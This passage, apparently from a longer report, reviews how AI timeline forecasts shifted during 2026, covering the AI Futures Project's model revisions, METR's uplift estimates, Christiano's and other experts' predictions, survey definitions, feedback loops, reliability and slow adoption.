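In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR's new test suite and newer models led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six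 months.

By August the team wanted an alternative to time horizons, since nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing a programmer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to wait = D × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

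Here U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift an automated coder would give, and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo set U₀ at 2, U₁ at 20 and D at 5 months, which gives 21 months and a date of May 2028. The date depends heavily on U₀, which nobody has measured well. It would move to May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2, the upper figure from METR's flawed trial, and to September 2027 with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Kokotajlo's overall date was earlier than May 2028 partly because uplift grows faster in the full model as AI automates more of the work.

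He was encouraged that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors admit they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

The August update also changed what the dates mean. Some of the authors had been allowing for government action and other delays, and some had not. They agreed to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates since then don't account for how likely a slowdown is.

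Lifland and colleagues then calculated from METR's report that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The team extended several recent trends and got dates for a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also reran the full model, keeping only the simulations in which AI's contribution had reached 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a contribution of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most of the simulations that reach 1.7. All the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

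### Whether the movement shows a weak method

Forecasters should move their dates earlier or later as evidence comes in, and this group has done both. The April and November revisions followed new measurements. The December revision is more worrying because the date moved by two years when the group corrected an assumption it had overlooked, fixed a bug and chose a less optimistic way to estimate the effect of partial automation. The model therefore can't be trusted to give the right year.

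November's change also looks too large for the evidence behind it. Lifland moved his forecast by about three years, mainly because of one report on one company. On METR's range, AI's contribution could be as low as 1.2. When a rough estimate is very unlikely under a model, part of the mismatch probably comes from error in the estimate. Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7 ignores that possibility. The simpler extrapolations are a useful check, but most also use data from Anthropic or METR, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

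The group's comparisons with its own scenario support the same conclusion. In August it judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027, but in November it put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario. These findings are compatible because the August figure combined many measures, including benchmark scores and revenue, while the November figure used one. But the group had earlier found that a closely related measure, AI's boost to software research, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, according to a passage quoted on the blog Second Thoughts. The change probably reflects both rapid growth in AI's effect on research over a few months and the difficulty of measuring that effect.

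The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees with the direction of the November revisions but thinks people should have made them months earlier. He suggests that METR's findings were predictable from what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own work. This is partly fair, though the August update did use Anthropic's staff surveys and discounted them because people overestimate how much AI helps. Other commentators have changed their views just as much. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that as he finished a video on why experts expected AGI later, new coding agents persuaded many of them that it was closer. When forecasters change their minds together after reading the same news, their opinions are not independent.

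### How earlier forecasts turned out

None of the headline dates has arrived yet, so only intermediate predictions can be scored. Kokotajlo's best result is his 2021 essay What 2026 Looks Like. Alexander calls it a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years, though he is not a neutral judge because he worked on AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. The essay predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China for 2024 and AI's victory over people at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in 2022. It also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not come.

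An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found in September 2025 that progress was about a month behind the scenario. The scenario was only six months old, so events had taken about a fifth longer than it predicted. It was less accurate about mid-2026. It predicted that China would have merged its leading AI projects by then, and the authors accept that this has not happened.

Several older forecasts now look much too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train a system comparable to the human brain and got a median of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040 for AGI. Alexander, quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, says Cotra and Davidson predicted spending and the price of computing well but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. Over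 five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain and 200% to a 243-fold gain. With newer data, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, also expected slower progress. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He now says underestimating the speed of AI progress is the most obvious way he has been wrong.

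### Current forecasts compared

In a November 2026 podcast interview, Paul Christiano said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He also put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

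He based his forecast partly on METR's report, so it is not independent of Lifland's, and partly on AI's performance on research problems. He thinks AI did more for mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that machine learning could be next. Machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it. The comparison is suggestive, but new training methods, unlike proofs, need experiments. Christiano is careful about such numbers, and in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) he says that any figure for the related risk of an AI takeover is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion".

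The Forecasting Research Institute reports much later dates from its surveys of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or chance | Condition | Made |
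|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated | November 2026 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year | Development does not slow | November 2026 |
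| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | None | July 2026 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as defined above | 2047 | It comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as defined above | 2050 | It comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

Because the last two rows are conditional, the 2050 date makes AGI seem closer than the forecasts imply. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Someone who held that view and gave 2050 as the midpoint if it happens would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

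Medians also don't show how much forecasters agree. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance within a year, so he considered a longer wait twice as likely.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

The same people can give very different dates when the wording changes. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for when all occupations could be fully automated. The first would seem to make the second possible, so most of the 69-year difference must come from how people respond to the questions. A later survey by AI Impacts produced a median of 2042, but a change of a few years means little when wording can shift the answer by decades.

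Metaculus users expect their two events only four years apart. The earlier one requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The later one also requires the system to pass harder tests and assemble a model car, so it depends on robotics too.

Lifland and his colleagues expect AI that can do all white-collar work to arrive soon after a superhuman AI researcher. The second milestone, AI that can do all white-collar work, is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, so answering the institute's question instead of their own would probably move their date by only a year or two. On their view, then, differing definitions explain less than a tenth of the 23-year gap between 2027 and 2050, and the rest is disagreement about what will happen.

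That calculation relies on their belief in a strong feedback loop, which is disputed. If automated research speeds up progress only slightly, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive ten years or more before AI that outperforms lawyers, doctors and managers at the non-physical parts of their jobs. Forecasters who agree about AI research could then still give dates a decade apart because they define the milestone differently.

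### Beliefs about feedback, reliability and adoption

The AI Futures Project's models show how much feedback matters. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the December 2025 model's median case, each doubling took 1.2 times as long, counting only improvements in research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments). If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 13 months in the first case and almost nine years in the second. The December model reached superintelligence sooner than that because computing power and coding also improved. Its median case was also far from certain, since successive doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations.

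Wiblin gives an example of weak feedback. A researcher told him that some tasks that took a year of a machine-learning PhD a decade ago now take an afternoon, thanks largely to shared code. Loosely speaking, those tasks became 365 times faster, yet overall progress stayed roughly steady. The example shows how easily harder problems and scarce computing power can offset a gain in productivity, though better tools for people are not the same as AI that replaces them.

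Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He doubts that companies can keep up the pace at which they have increased the computing power used for reinforcement learning and for letting models think longer. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in December 2025, when he thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. Public indexes had not shown a slowdown by September 2026, but Ord's forecast starts in 2027.

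Forecasters also disagree about reliability. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle third, so a company that tried to rely entirely on AI would still need people for the tasks the model never completes.

Jobs without clear instructions are harder still. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put a model in charge of a café in Stockholm. The model hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. This was in the first half of 2026, and some newer results are much better. Christiano cites a test by the Center for AI Safety based on freelance jobs that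 take people about ten hours. A year ago AI completed under 2% of them acceptably, and it now completes about 40%. Freelance jobs are more self-contained than running a café, but the improvement is strong evidence that AI is quickly becoming more reliable on at least some paid work.

In September 2026 Yann LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that systems trained mainly on text don't learn enough about how the physical world works to plan in it, and that AI needs a different design. If he is right, forecasters can't date AGI by extending today's trends. But AI research is largely mathematics and code, where language models are strongest, so they might help find the design he wants. Kokotajlo expects new methods of this kind soon after AI begins to speed up research dramatically.

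Slow adoption is another common reason for late dates. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, cited the real world's "enormous inertia" to explain why many people had lengthened their forecasts, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Offices, hospitals and governments may take decades to reorganise around a new technology. However, a superhuman AI researcher would exist even if only one company used it, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI likewise covers what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Slow adoption should therefore explain little of the gap between 2027 and 2050, though it could add many years to forecasts of explosive economic growth.
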